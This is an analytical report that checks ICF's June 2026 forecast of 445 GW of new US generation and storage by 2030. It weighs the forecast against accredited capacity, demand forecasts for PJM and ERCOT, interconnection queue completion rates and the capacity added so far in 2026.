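# ICF's forecast of 445 GW of new US power capacity by 2030, and how to check it

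## What ICF forecast and the terms needed to read it

In June 2026 the consulting firm ICF forecast that the United States would add about 445 gigawatts (GW) of power plants and batteries from 2026 through 2030. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Electricity demand was rising fast at the time. *Rising current*, an earlier ICF report (Batra, Harris and colleagues, 2025), describes how American electricity use stayed almost flat for two decades before data centers and new factories pushed it up again. Whether 445 GW is enough to meet the growing demand depends on how much of it will be working when demand is highest and on where it is built.

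ICF, based in Reston, Virginia, has advised governments and companies since 1969. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $474.5 million, with 39% from US federal agencies and 35% from commercial clients, according to ICF's *Second Quarter Business Results in Line with Company Expectations* (2026). Most of its commercial work is in energy, mainly running efficiency and load-management programs for utilities, so ICF sells one of the measures it recommends.

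The forecast appeared on 25 June in ICF's *Electricity demand growth*, a free downloadable report. A press release and a web page summarize the main results, but neither includes the share of each technology's capacity that ICF counts on at peak demand, the plant closures it assumes, or its starting figures for demand in each region.

### The headline numbers

Solar makes up 177 GW of the 445 GW and battery storage 120 GW, together two thirds of the total. Onshore wind adds 62 GW, and gas plants that feed the public grid add 77 GW. The gas figure excludes plants that data centers and factories build on their own sites for their own use. These four figures, which Utility Dive took from the report, add up to 436 GW, and the published accounts do not break down the remaining 9 GW or so. ICF calls the full 445 GW generation capacity, although batteries only store electricity and return it with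 some loss.

ICF expects the US to add 68 GW in 2026, 76 GW in 2027 and about 100 GW in each of the three years after that, so about two thirds of the new capacity would come in 2028 or later. ICF's new forecast averages 89 GW a year, compared with about 40 GW a year installed over the five years before *Rising current*, by Batra and colleagues' count.

ICF expects only about 191 GW of the 445 GW, or 43%, to contribute at times of peak load. It expects total electricity use to grow from 2026 levels by 21% by 2030 and 39% by 2035, and the yearly peak to grow by 14% and 25% over the same periods. The capacity additions cover five calendar years, while the demand growth to 2030 covers four. By 2035, ICF expects total demand to rise 43% in PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for the District of Columbia and 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, and 14.3% in New York.

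ICF (2026) wrote in its release that the country has about 26 GW of capacity beyond the minimum that reliability requires, roughly 3% of the total, and will have about 20 GW in 2030. This surplus shrinks slightly despite five years of record building because the new capacity has to meet a growing peak, supply the reserves that must grow with it, and replace old plants that close.

### The terms, on a small invented grid

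Gigawatts (GW) measure how fast electricity flows at a given moment, while terawatt-hours (TWh) measure how much flows over a period. A 1 GW plant running at full capacity delivers 1 TWh in 1,000 hours and would deliver 8.76 TWh if it ran for all 8,760 hours of a year.

Customers on a hypothetical grid draw 6 GW on average, so they use 52.6 TWh over the year, which is their total demand. On the hottest evening in August they draw 10 GW, which is the grid's *peak demand*. If a data center opens that draws 1 GW day and night, total demand rises by 8.76 TWh, or 17%, while the peak rises by 1 GW, or 10%. ICF forecasts the same pattern nationally, with total demand up 21% by 2030 and the peak up 14%. Batra and colleagues (2025) say this is because most of the new demand comes from data centers and industrial sites that are always on.

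Before the data center arrives, the grid has 11 GW of gas plants, 5 GW of solar and 2 GW of batteries. These figures are *nameplate capacity*, the most that a plant or battery can deliver under ideal conditions. ICF's 445 GW is also a sum of nameplate capacities. All the numbers in the table are made up but plausible.

| | Nameplate capacity (GW) | Output in a year (TWh) | Capacity factor | Counted on at peak (GW) |
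|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 11 | 42.6 | 44% | 9.9 |
| Solar | 5 | 10.0 | 23% | 0.5 |
| Batteries | 2 | none of their own | – | 1.4 |
| Total | 18 | 52.6 | – | 11.8 |

The *capacity factor* is a plant's average output over the year as a share of its nameplate capacity. For the solar farms, it is 10 TWh divided by the 43.8 TWh they would produce at full capacity all year, or 23%. Utility Dive reported ICF's ranges for real plants, which depend on market and operating conditions. In a year, 1 GW of solar yields 1 to 3 TWh, and 1 GW of combined-cycle gas yields 6 to 8 TWh. Combined-cycle plants are efficient because they use waste heat to drive a second turbine. Dividing these ranges by 8.76 TWh, the yearly output of 1 GW running constantly at full capacity, gives capacity factors of about 11% to 34% for solar and 68% to 91% for gas. At the middle of each range, it takes 3.5 GW of solar to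 match the yearly output of 1 GW of gas.

That comparison covers energy over a year, so it is the wrong one for judging the risk of shortages. The last column of the table holds *accredited capacity*, the part of nameplate capacity that planners count on when that risk is highest. The invented gas plants run at less than half their potential over the year, mostly because demand is low at times such as April nights, yet planners can count on 90% of their capacity on the August evening. Solar has a capacity factor of 23% but counts for only 10%, since the sun is low by then. The batteries produce no net energy but count for 70%. The two measures are easy to confuse. Windtech International (2026), for example, attributed the drop from 445 GW to 191 GW to differing capacity factors, but the drop depends on how much each technology can deliver in the hours when shortages are most likely.

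The *reserve margin* is capacity above forecast peak demand, as a percentage of that peak. With 11.8 GW accredited against a peak of 10 GW, the invented grid has a margin of 18%. Using nameplate capacity would overstate the margin at 80%. Batra and colleagues, using accredited figures, called 15% generally healthy and put the national margin at around 24% in 2025. Pew Charitable Trusts' *With US electricity demand set to skyrocket the call for solutions accelerates* (2025) gives 15% to 20% as the typical range.

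The *reliability requirement*, the capacity a region needs to meet its reliability standard, determines how large the margin should be. The common US standard allows one shortage event in ten years, or an average of 0.1 days a year. Planners simulate the grid under many combinations of weather and breakdowns to find the capacity that brings expected shortages down to that level. DiGangi (2026), in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*, reports on a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In the study's worst case for PJM, shortages would occur on more than 13 days a year, over a hundred times what PJM's planning criterion allows.

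Suppose simulations show that the invented grid needs 11.5 GW, which is 15% above its peak. The grid has 11.8 GW, so its *spare capacity*, the accredited capacity above the requirement, is 0.3 GW, or 2.5% of what it has. ICF calls this quantity excess capacity and puts it at 26 GW for the whole country. Pew Charitable Trusts, however, uses "excess" for the entire reserve margin. A grid with an 18% reserve margin, like this one, can have very little capacity to spare for a new customer.

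The data center raises the peak to 11 GW. With the same 15% reserve margin, the requirement rises to 12.65 GW, so the grid goes from a 0.3 GW surplus to a 0.85 GW shortfall. At the percentages in the table, closing that gap would take a little under 1 GW of new gas plants or 8.5 GW of solar alone. A mix that counted for 43% of its nameplate capacity, the average across ICF's 445 GW, would need to total about 2 GW.

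The requirement also changes whenever planners revise their forecast of the peak, even if nobody builds or closes a plant, so any estimate of spare capacity depends partly on a demand forecast. S&P Global (2026) explained that PJM lowered its near-term forecast for 2026 by counting only projects with firm construction commitments or service agreements, and that its near-term requirement fell as a result. PJM raised its forecast for later years, so the requirement for those years will rise too.

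### Two versions of the claim about PJM and ERCOT

ICF wrote in its release that PJM and ERCOT (the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which runs the grid for most of the state) "have no excess generating capacity available to reliably support additional demand growth". But Utility Dive, whose account draws on the report itself, wrote that they have no spare capacity for growth "beyond next year", meaning after 2027.

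The difference is large for a company that wants to connect a data center in early 2027. Under the first wording, no existing capacity is left to back up the data center, so the company must wait for new plants, bring its own or agree to cut its use when supply runs short. Under the second, the grid can still absorb growth through 2027, and problems start in 2028.

Other accounts don't settle the matter because they are based on the release. The American Public Power Association repeated its wording almost unchanged, and Windtech International added the word "currently".

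Both versions could be true if ICF sets aside capacity for the growth it expects through 2027 before calculating the surplus. In the invented grid, once planners add a 0.26 GW factory opening next year to the forecast, the factory and the reserves it needs would use all 0.3 GW. The grid could serve the factory but would have no spare capacity for anyone else. This is a guess, because ICF's release does not explain the calculation.

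Other statements by ICF's staff about PJM are more consistent with the release. Utility Dive itself quotes the firm's analysts as saying that high-growth regions "already" have little or no extra capacity. In *How load flexibility buys time for America's data center boom*, two ICF executives, Muthiah and Parmar (2026), pointed out that PJM's latest capacity auction, in which it buys accredited capacity ahead of time, ended with a shortage for 2027/2028. They estimated that PJM can add a net 16.2 GW of accredited capacity through 2030, enough for about 13.5 GW of new demand that needs uninterrupted service, while PJM forecasts about 30 GW of new demand. In that calculation, the room for growth depends on capacity that PJM has yet to add.

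In ICF's 2025 figures, Batra and colleagues gave an illustrative count of existing plants, firm projects and announced closures, in which ERCOT tightens in 2026 and PJM by 2028. That count is a year older than the new forecast and leaves out any further plants that investors might find profitable to build. Still, the different dates are a reason to test the claim separately for each grid.

This report checks ICF's forecast by estimating demand and what developers will build, converting the new plants and batteries into accredited capacity, and subtracting the reliability requirement. It then applies the same test to PJM and to ERCOT, and covers what can serve new customers while the plants are under construction.

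## Estimating how much demand will grow

Much of the 21% growth in electricity use that ICF expects by 2030 would come from data centers and factories that aren't finished yet, so a forecaster has to judge which of them are likely to be completed.

Demand from homes, shops and small businesses is easier to forecast than demand from a *large load*, meaning a single customer with very high demand. It depends on population, income, weather and appliance efficiency, and utilities have decades of records to fit a model to. A large load's demand depends on a company's investment plans, which can change. Planners therefore forecast large loads project by project and add the result to the forecast for everything else.

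### From requests to a forecast

The forecaster starts with the requests for service that large customers have made to their utilities. PJM asks its utilities for these requests every July, examines them through the autumn and publishes a forecast in January (Mooney, *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*, 2026). For its next forecast, PJM is adding an independent estimate by the consulting firm Charles River Associates. Two of the firm's consultants described the method to PJM's load forecasting committee in August (Stover and Patria, *LAS Meeting*, 2026).

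**The forecaster first removes duplicates.** A developer in a hurry may apply at several sites, or to several utilities, and build at only one site. Utilities can't see each other's applications, so the forecaster needs a list that covers many utilities. Charles River merges the utilities' submissions with two commercial databases of data center projects. It separates true duplicates, where two records describe one project, from cases where a developer is pursuing several options and may build only one. It also treats a company's buildings within two miles of each other as one campus, because the company decides on them together.

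The next step is to filter out speculative requests. In its capacity auctions, PJM counts only firm projects, which have a service agreement or a construction commitment. Charles River sorts projects into three tiers, from early proposals with uncertain financing to sites with leased space or power already flowing. Utilities' own filters differ a good deal. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, complained to PJM of "widely varying standards" and said outsiders did not know the thresholds even at the stricter utilities.

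Some utilities now make it expensive for developers to reserve power for projects they may not build. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Indiana Michigan Power, which requires its largest new customers to sign contracts of at least 12 years and bills them for at least 80% of the contracted capacity, whether or not they use it. These terms discourage developers who are considering several sites from signing a contract for each one.

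**A completion rate accounts for projects that look real but still fail.** Charles River estimates it from the history of earlier projects, using a hazard function that gives the chance in each period that a project moves forward, stays in the queue or drops out. The chance of dropping out rises with the age of the request. Stover and Patria gave no single completion rate for data centers. The drop-out percentages in their presentation are for power plants, not data centers.

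**The next step is to estimate the size and timing of the load.** Customers rarely draw all the power they request, so PJM assumes that a data center will use 70% of its final capacity unless the utility can support another figure. Demand also rises gradually as owners install equipment, and PJM assumes it takes at least 36 months from opening to reach its full level. Charles River found that bigger campuses add more megawatts at a time but take longer to reach full demand. In its illustration, where all campuses start at the same time, small ones could reach full demand by 2028, medium ones by 2030 and large ones by 2036.

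**Forecasters also add ordinary growth.** PJM models homes, businesses and industry from figures such as household numbers, employment and economic output, and runs the result through 403 weather scenarios. It adds demand from electric vehicles and subtracts rooftop solar. Existing data centers are already in the historical records, so a model fitted to those records will project some data center growth, and adding the new projects then counts that growth twice. PJM avoids this by removing known data centers from the history and adding the whole accepted load back at the end.

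### A request for 1,000 MW, worked through

Suppose customers on the previous section's invented grid, which has a 10 GW peak, have requested 1,000 megawatts (MW), or 1 GW, for data centers that open in January 2028. The forecaster wants to estimate their effect on the July 2030 peak. The 70% and the 36 months in this example come from PJM's rules, and the other numbers are made up.

| Step | Assumption | MW left |
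|---|---|---|
| Requests received | – | 1,000 |
| Remove duplicates | One 200 MW project appears twice | 800 |
| Remove speculative requests | 200 MW has neither land nor financing | 600 |
| Apply a completion rate | 80% of the rest gets built | 480 |
| Apply PJM's utilization rate | Customers use 70% of their capacity | 336 |
| Apply the ramp | 30 of 36 months have passed by July 2030 | 280 |

So 1,000 MW of requests adds 280 MW to the 2030 peak, assuming the data centers reach their own peak demand in the same hour as the whole grid. If ordinary demand grows by 0.5% a year from 2026, it adds about another 200 MW, bringing the total rise to 4.8%. Counting the requests in full would make the total rise 12%.

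The energy forecast also needs the *load factor*, a customer's average demand as a share of its peak demand. Dominion, the utility serving Northern Virginia's data centers, reported a load factor of 82% for its large data centers in 2024, according to Wilson and colleagues. At that rate, the 336 MW would amount to about 2.4 TWh a year once the sites are full.

Because the steps multiply, two forecasters with the same list of projects can reach very different answers from modest, defensible differences in their assumptions. With a completion rate of 60% and utilization of 60%, the addition to the 2030 peak falls to 180 MW. With 90% and 85%, it rises to about 380 MW.

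A data center's advertised size may understate the power it draws from the grid, because companies often count only the computing equipment and leave out cooling and other support. Charles River multiplies the equipment's power by 1.32 to estimate the whole site's, so a data center advertised at 100 MW may draw 132 MW.

### Checking the projects against a national total

A project-by-project count can be wrong for many projects at once, because all the developers are relying on the same chip factories and the same future customers. Charles River therefore makes a second, top-down estimate of growth, and uses the project list mainly to estimate where and when that growth will happen.

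The top-down estimate starts with the power US data centers would use if nothing limited their growth. Stover and Patria divide this into ordinary computing, training AI models, and inference, which means running those models for users. They project that inference will grow from a small base by 75% a year until 2032, assuming that people adopt AI along the same curve as the internet but faster. They project that total data center demand will grow by 17% a year until 2032 and 3% a year after that. They assign 35% of this demand to PJM, which is its present share.

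Next they apply a ceiling, set each year by whichever is scarcest of power, chips and metals. One material used in packaging chips is already short, and they expect the gap to reach 40% by 2028. When demand hits the ceiling, the next year's growth starts from the lower figure:

*next year's demand = the lower of this year's demand and this year's ceiling × (1 + growth rate)*

If companies want 100 GW, the ceiling is 80 GW and growth is 10%, the next year's demand is 88 GW rather than 110 GW. The reasoning is that companies that cannot get power become more efficient or postpone their plans, so part of the unmet demand never returns. The 88 GW is then subject to that year's ceiling.

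Finally, the firm reconciles the two estimates. If the project list exceeds the ceiling, it assumes that some projects will be delayed, move to other regions, ramp up more slowly, generate their own power or be dropped. In later years, when the list falls short of the top-down demand, the firm adds generic projects with no name or location yet. It was due to present final results on 14 October 2026.

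This method suits PJM, which wants to know how much load it will have to serve, but it is a poor starting point for asking whether power plants will keep pace with demand. One of its ceilings is the supply of power, so the forecast can never run far ahead of supply, and a shortage shows up as data centers that went elsewhere. Testing a buildout like ICF's requires a demand figure calculated before that ceiling is applied. ICF has not published enough about its method to show whether its 21% was calculated before or after applying such a ceiling.

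Demand that never reaches the public grid also complicates the estimate. Charles River leaves a data center out of its grid forecast while it runs entirely on its own generators. Wilson and colleagues note that PacifiCorp, a utility in the western states, has dropped new data centers from its forecasts because it expects them to bring their own supply. They also cite a count by Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, in which only 9% of planned data centers include on-site generation, but those projects make up a third of the planned capacity. ICF's 77 GW of new gas excludes on-site plants. If its demand forecast includes the data centers those plants serve, comparing demand with supply makes power on the grid look scarcer than it is.

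### Why total demand outgrows the peak

Data centers run day and night, so they raise total demand by a larger percentage than peak demand, as the data center on the invented grid did. How much larger depends on the load factor. The US grid as a whole has a load factor of about 60%, according to Wilson and colleagues at the consulting firm Grid Strategies, compared with 82% for Dominion's large data centers.

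Load factors can also help test a forecast. If today's peak demand is 100, average demand is 60. ICF forecasts 21% growth in average demand, which adds 12.6, and 14% growth in peak demand, which adds 14. Dividing 12.6 by 14 gives a load factor of 90% for all the new demand combined.

That load factor is high. Duke Energy, a large utility in the Southeast and Midwest, plans on 80% for new large loads, close to Dominion's 82%, and the new demand also includes homes and offices, whose use varies far more. Wilson and colleagues found an even higher load factor, 96%, in the combined forecasts of US planners. Part of the explanation is harmless. In New York, electric heating adds to winter use without raising the summer peak, which pushes the load factor of the state's new demand to an odd-looking 150%. But Wilson and colleagues also suspect that some planners assume data centers run at close to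 100%, which they call unrealistic.

If the new demand has a load factor of 82%, a 14% rise in the peak would mean a 19% rise in total use. So ICF's two figures don't fit together perfectly, and the total is probably the less reliable one. This matters less for judging the risk of shortages, because the peak determines how much capacity is needed.

### ICF's 21% against other national forecasts

ICF's forecast of 21% growth from 2026 to 2030 works out to 4.9% a year. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal government's energy statistics agency, publishes a monthly short-term outlook that can be used to check the start of that period, since it runs to the end of the next calendar year. In June 2026 the EIA expected the country to use 4,271 TWh in 2026 and 4,397 TWh in 2027, an increase of 3%, as DiSavino reported in *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026).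 Use would then have to grow by about 5.5% a year from 2028 through 2030 to reach ICF's 21%.

EIA has since lowered its growth forecast for 2027. Walton (2026), in *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*, reports that by September EIA expected growth of about 2%. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports EIA's October forecast of 2.2% for 2026 and 1.6% for 2027. If demand grows 1.6% in 2027, it would have to grow 6% a year in the later years.

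The newest edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) came out on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026) reports its forecast that power generation, which differs slightly from consumption, will grow 2.7% in 2026 and 1.2% in 2027. A mild summer explains some of the weakness because it reduced home air conditioning, but weather is not the only cause. In the October outlook, growth in the commercial sector, which includes data centers, already slows from 3.7% in 2026 to 2.8% in 2027.

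EIA also looks further ahead in its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), which it presents as alternative futures, not predictions. The 2025 edition showed demand rising 9% by 2030 in its reference case and 12% with high economic growth, according to Axios' *Electricity demand to rise 78% by 2050, study says* (2025). ICF's forecast, also from 2025, was much higher. Batra and colleagues pointed out that EIA's 2025 edition left out the latest forecasts from PJM, ERCOT and other regions.

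Wilson and colleagues also look as far as 2030. They add up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators file with the federal energy regulator, along with a few later updates. In the November 2025 edition, the combined forecasts showed the summer peak rising by 166 GW from 2025 to 2030, with data centers accounting for about 90 GW of the increase. The survey gives two figures for growth in total electricity use, 32% and 29%. The difference appears to come from a late update for the Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for the central plains, which only the first figure includes.

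| Forecast | Period | Total use, growth per year | Peak, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICF, June 2026 | 2026–2030 | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| US planners combined, from Wilson and colleagues | 2025–2030 | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| The same, with 25 GW fewer data centers | 2025–2030 | – | 3.2% |
| EIA, June 2026, from DiSavino | 2026–2027 | 3.0% | – |
| EIA, October 2026, from Enerdata | 2026–2027 | 1.6% | – |
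| EIA, November 2026, generation only, from EconoTimes | 2026–2027 | 1.2% | – |

The third row subtracts the roughly 25 GW of data center demand that Wilson and colleagues think the planners' forecasts overstate. That leaves peak growth of 141 GW, or about 3.2% a year. ICF's peak forecast is almost the same.

I'd be wary of calling this confirmation.

Batra and colleagues state under their charts that ICF's 2025 forecast drew on the same filings by grid operators and utilities. If the 2026 forecast did too, the two figures were bound to be close.

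ICF's forecast of total use is harder to reconcile with EIA's. If EIA's October growth rates hold, US electricity use would have to grow by about 277 TWh a year from 2028 through 2030 to reach ICF's level, compared with about 69 TWh in 2027. The planners' combined forecasts, before any discount, average 279 TWh of growth a year. So EIA can be right about 2027 and ICF about 2030 only if annual growth quadruples in 2028 and then stays at a pace that Wilson and colleagues consider inflated.

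Some jump in demand is plausible because large data centers draw little power in their first year and much more by their third. When Wilson and colleagues wrote, developers planned to open sixteen data centers of 1 GW or more in 2026 and 2027, with a combined demand of nearly 30 GW, and had begun building about half of them. But if the largest campuses take as long to fill as Charles River expects, a good part of their demand will arrive after 2030.

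### ICF's three forecasts side by side

ICF has published a national demand forecast in each of the past three years, starting with *Power surge* (Chandramowli, Cook and colleagues, 2024).

| ICF forecast | Measured from | Total use | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Chandramowli and colleagues | 2024 | +9% by 2028, +18% by 2033, +57% by 2050 | +5% by 2028, +11% by 2033 |
| 2025, Batra and colleagues | 2023 | +25% by 2030, +78% by 2050 | +14% by 2030, +54% by 2050 |
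| 2026, ICF | 2026 | +21% by 2030, +39% by 2035 | +14% by 2030, +25% by 2035 |

ICF's growth forecasts of 25% and 21% in the table both end in 2030, but the first covers seven years and the second covers four, so the smaller figure does not mean that ICF lowered its forecast. The two would give the same level of use in 2030 if use had grown by 3.3% between 2023 and 2026. It has probably grown by more than that, since both 2024 and 2025 set records and EIA expects growth of about 2% in 2026 alone. The second forecast therefore probably implies higher use in 2030 than the first.

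If the true figure is 5%, the new forecast implies that electricity use in 2030 will be about 27% above 2023, slightly higher than the 25% ICF forecast a year earlier.

Yearly growth rates, by contrast, exaggerate the change. They rise from 2.2% in the 2024 forecast to 3.2% in the 2025 forecast and 4.9% in the 2026 forecast. Most of the rise from 3.2% to 4.9% comes from the later starting year. The 2025 forecast started from 2023, so its average included some slow years. On the same assumption of 5% total growth from 2023 to 2026, it already implied growth of about 4.5% a year from 2026 to 2030.

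In both years, ICF forecast that peak demand would grow by 14%. The later forecast is still an increase, because the peak would have to rise by 14% in four years instead of seven, from a starting point that is probably higher.

The 2050 figures in the first two forecasts are roughly comparable because their base years are only a year apart, and they show a real upward revision from 57% to 78%. The 2024 forecast's summary has no figure for 2030, so comparing it with the later forecasts for that year requires interpolation. Nobody outside ICF can precisely compare the three forecasts for 2030 in terawatt-hours until the firm publishes its starting level for 2026.

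While other forecasters have raised their estimates, ISO New England, the grid operator for the six New England states, cut its ten-year growth forecast from 17% in 2024 to 11% in 2025 and about 9% in 2026, according to Developments Today's *New England still expects growth, just less of it*. It now expects people to buy fewer electric cars and heat pumps after changes in government policy. A national figure like ICF's combines regions where growth forecasts are rising with regions where they are falling.

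### Whether the forecasts run too high

Forecasters have tended to overestimate electricity demand, according to an August 2025 white paper by Hibbard, Ario, Maley and Li of Analysis Group, an economic consulting firm. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, commissioned the paper. The consultants examined half a century of demand and forecasts through 2035. They also argue that the growth now forecast is "not out of line with historical experience", so the industry could meet it through normal planning even if it occurs.

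The second argument holds for percentages. Wilson and colleagues give average growth of 8.5% a year in the 1950s, 7.4% in the 1960s and 4.2% in the 1970s, compared with ICF's 4.9%. But the grid was far smaller then, and the utilities of the 1960s had been building at that pace for years. Today's utilities have been through two decades of growth below 1% a year. History shows that the rate is possible, but not that the industry can reach it by 2028.

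Comparing the requests with what the data center industry could plausibly build gives more direct evidence of inflation. The planners expect 90 GW of new data center demand by 2030, while the investment bank TD Cowen estimated 65 GW from expected chip shipments. Wilson and colleagues get their 25 GW from this difference. The tracking firm Cleanview had about 60 GW of projects on its list. But the chip estimate dates from mid-2024, which is a long time ago in this industry, and Cleanview may not know of every project.

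The Maryland Office of People's Counsel made a similar comparison for PJM and concluded that the utilities' requests for the next five years "massively overshoot" national forecasts. According to an article in RTO Insider, a trade publication, most of the projects now requesting power from utilities may never receive it. In Texas alone, customers have asked to connect about 177 GW, nearly twice the data center growth that planners expect nationwide by 2030.

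However, those requests are not forecasts, and the filters described above are meant to reduce them. For example, PJM's stricter rules for 2026 contributed to a lower forecast for the next few years. The argument about inflated forecasts is over how much exaggeration remains after filtering.

Those who expect strong growth reply that it has already started. In 2022 planners expected the national peak to rise by 18 GW by 2025, and it rose by about 25 GW, according to Wilson and colleagues. The country used a record amount of electricity in 2025, and EIA expects businesses to use more than homes in 2026 for the first time. Xcel Energy, a utility serving Minnesota, Colorado and other states, sold 3% more power to its customers in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after adjusting for weather, EconoTimes reports. None of the utility chiefs CNBC interviewed in November expected growth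 to slow, but they were speaking at an investor conference and so were hardly neutral.

This evidence shows that the boom is real, but it supports the forecasts less strongly. Observed growth so far is 2% or 3% a year, and ICF's forecast requires about twice that. The 2022 underestimate is also weak evidence about today's forecasts, because planners have since raised their five-year forecasts of growth in peak demand from 24 GW to 166 GW and could easily have overcorrected.

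PJM has begun to compare its data center forecasts with the demand that utilities recorded, and will publish the results every May, as Boyd explained in *Data Center Accuracy Report* (2026). A few years of results would let forecasters replace assumed completion rates and ramps with measured ones. For now there is little history to compare, and Boyd cautions that the older forecasts may include demand from sources other than data centers.

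For now, 14% is a reasonable central estimate of growth in the peak by 2030, though actual growth could fall further below that than rise above it. Wilson and colleagues put the 2025 peak at about 829 GW, counting each region's peak separately, so 14% growth would add 115 to 120 GW. Delays may matter as much as cancellations. If all the growth ICF forecasts arrived a year late, the 2030 peak would be about 30 GW below its forecast, which is more than the 26 GW of spare capacity ICF finds in the entire country.

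## Estimating how much capacity will be built

Power plant developers, like data center developers, propose far more projects than they finish. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a federal research center in California, found that developers were seeking to connect 2,061 GW of plants and batteries to the US grid at the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the lab's July 2026 findings. That is almost five times the 445 GW that ICF expects by 2030. Most of these projects will never operate, so a forecaster has to judge how many will, and when.

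### From a request to a working plant

A developer first files an *interconnection* request with the grid operator or local utility. Interconnection is the study and construction needed to connect a plant to the grid, and the list of pending requests is called the interconnection queue. Engineers work out what new lines and equipment the grid would need to take the plant's power, and how much of the cost the developer must pay. If the developer accepts, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement.

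The developer also has to secure land, permits, equipment, financing and a buyer for the power, in an order that varies by project. Construction, testing and operation follow. Projects drop out throughout this process.

| Stage reached | How much gets finished |
|---|---|
| Interconnection request | 13% of the capacity requested in 2000–2020 was online by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75% |
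| Signed agreement | 42% of the capacity with agreements signed in 2000–2021 was online by the end of 2024, and developers had withdrawn 43% |
| Permits and financing | Berkeley Lab's queue data do not cover this stage |
| Due online within months | In August 2025 developers planned to add 64 GW that year, and they added 53 GW, or 83% |

The figures for requests are Berkeley Lab's latest. Those for signed agreements come from the previous edition, *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025). A signed agreement is weak evidence that a plant will be built, since developers had completed 271 GW of the projects with agreements and abandoned 281 GW, not counting those still in progress. The plans for 2025 come from EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity* (2025).

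Completion rates also vary by technology. By the end of 2024, 17% of the gas capacity requested in 2000–2019 was operating, compared with 15% of wind, 9% of solar and 5% of stand-alone batteries. The battery figure is low partly because 30% of the requested battery capacity was still moving through the queue.

Even successful projects are taking longer. In the regions that record both dates, Rand and colleagues found that the typical plant finished in 2024 had signed its agreement 35 months earlier, compared with 19 months for plants finished in 2015. At the 2024 pace, a project that signs after the end of 2027 is more likely than not to miss ICF's 2030 cutoff. In August 2026 PJM accepted 715 projects, totaling more than 200 GW, into a study process that takes one to two years, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). A project that finished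 the study in one year and then took the typical 35 months would open in the second half of 2030.

### Testing 445 GW against the queue

Berkeley Lab's latest count gives the share of each technology's queue that has a draft or signed agreement. The third column below is that share multiplied by the queue's total capacity, in gigawatts.

| | In the queue, end of 2025 (GW) | With a draft or signed agreement (GW) | ICF's additions, 2026–2030 (GW) |
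|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 773 | 247 | 177 |
| Storage, almost all batteries | 749 | 165 | 120 |
| Wind | 220 | 73 | 62 |
| Gas | 253 | 46 | 77 |

Across all technologies, 536 GW had a draft or signed agreement. If about half of that is built, as in the past, it will supply roughly 265 GW. Reaching ICF's forecast of 445 GW would then require another 180 GW from projects that had no agreement at the start of 2026. That is 12% of the other 1,525 GW in the queue, close to the historical 13% for all requests. But the requests counted in that 13% had at least five years to reach operation, and many had far longer. The projects without agreements would have to nearly match that rate by the end of 2030, and many of them still have years of study ahead.

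Past experience may understate how much capacity will be built. Federal rules adopted in 2023 discourage speculative requests by making developers pay larger deposits and show that they control the land they plan to use. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW in 2025, and the remaining projects should be sounder on average. By June 2026, more than 22% of projects had an approved agreement, and S&P Global (2026) took the rising share as an early sign that the new rules are working.

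Some of the abandoned projects may have been real, though. Withdrawals were heaviest in the second half of 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi, the data company that compiles the queue records with Berkeley Lab. In *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)*, the company attributes them partly to that summer's changes in tax law. Berkeley Lab considers it too early to judge the reforms.

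### What ICF counts as a firm project

ICF's 2025 report separated "firm builds" from everything else in the queue. In the notes to a chart of reserve margins, Batra and colleagues counted a project as firm if any one of these was true:

- it had signed an interconnection agreement;
- it was under construction;
- it had cleared a capacity auction;
- it met two of three further conditions, namely full permits, full financing and a contract to sell at least half of its output.

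Most of these are demanding, but a signed agreement alone is not, because nearly half of the capacity with one used to drop out. Unless ICF later discounted those projects, its 2025 count of firm builds was probably too high.

It is unclear whether the 2026 report keeps these criteria, because ICF does not define a firm project in its release or on its web page for the report. ICF also does not state how much of the 445 GW comes from projects already under way and how much from plants it expects investors to propose later. That split would help readers judge the forecast's reliability more than any other unpublished number, because the two kinds of capacity carry such different risks.

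### Additions in 2026

The first year of the forecast is nearly over, so it is the easiest to check. ICF expected 68 GW of new capacity in 2026. EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), published in February, gives 86 GW, and S&P Global's *US Grid Outlook 2026* (2026), published in July, gives more than 90 GW.

The two higher figures add up what developers plan to build, while ICF's estimates what they will finish. S&P Global also distinguishes planned capacity from what it expects to be finished. In June, after 16 GW had entered service by the end of April, its analysts saw a "credible path to over 70 GW". Plans taken directly from the queue are an even less reliable guide to what will be built. According to Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*, projects totaling nearly 600 GW were slated for 2026, but only 95 GW was under construction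 and likely to come online.

EIA's newest data run to the end of September, and Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026) reports them by technology.

| GW | Total | Solar | Batteries | Wind | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICF's forecast for 2026 | 68 | – | – | – | – |
| Plans for 2026, EIA, February | 86 | 43.4 | 24 | 11.8 | 6.3 |
| Expected in 2026, S&P Global, June | over 70 | 38 | 22 | 11 | 7 |
| Plans for 2026, S&P Global, July | over 90 | 51.2 | 25.7 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
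| Added, October 2025 to September 2026 | 61.6 | 27.6 | 18.2 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

The bottom row covers October 2025 through September 2026, so the total for calendar year 2026 will exceed 61.6 GW only if more capacity is added in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the fourth quarter of 2025. That increase would have to be about 6 GW for the total to reach ICF's 68 GW, and 24 GW for it to reach 86 GW.

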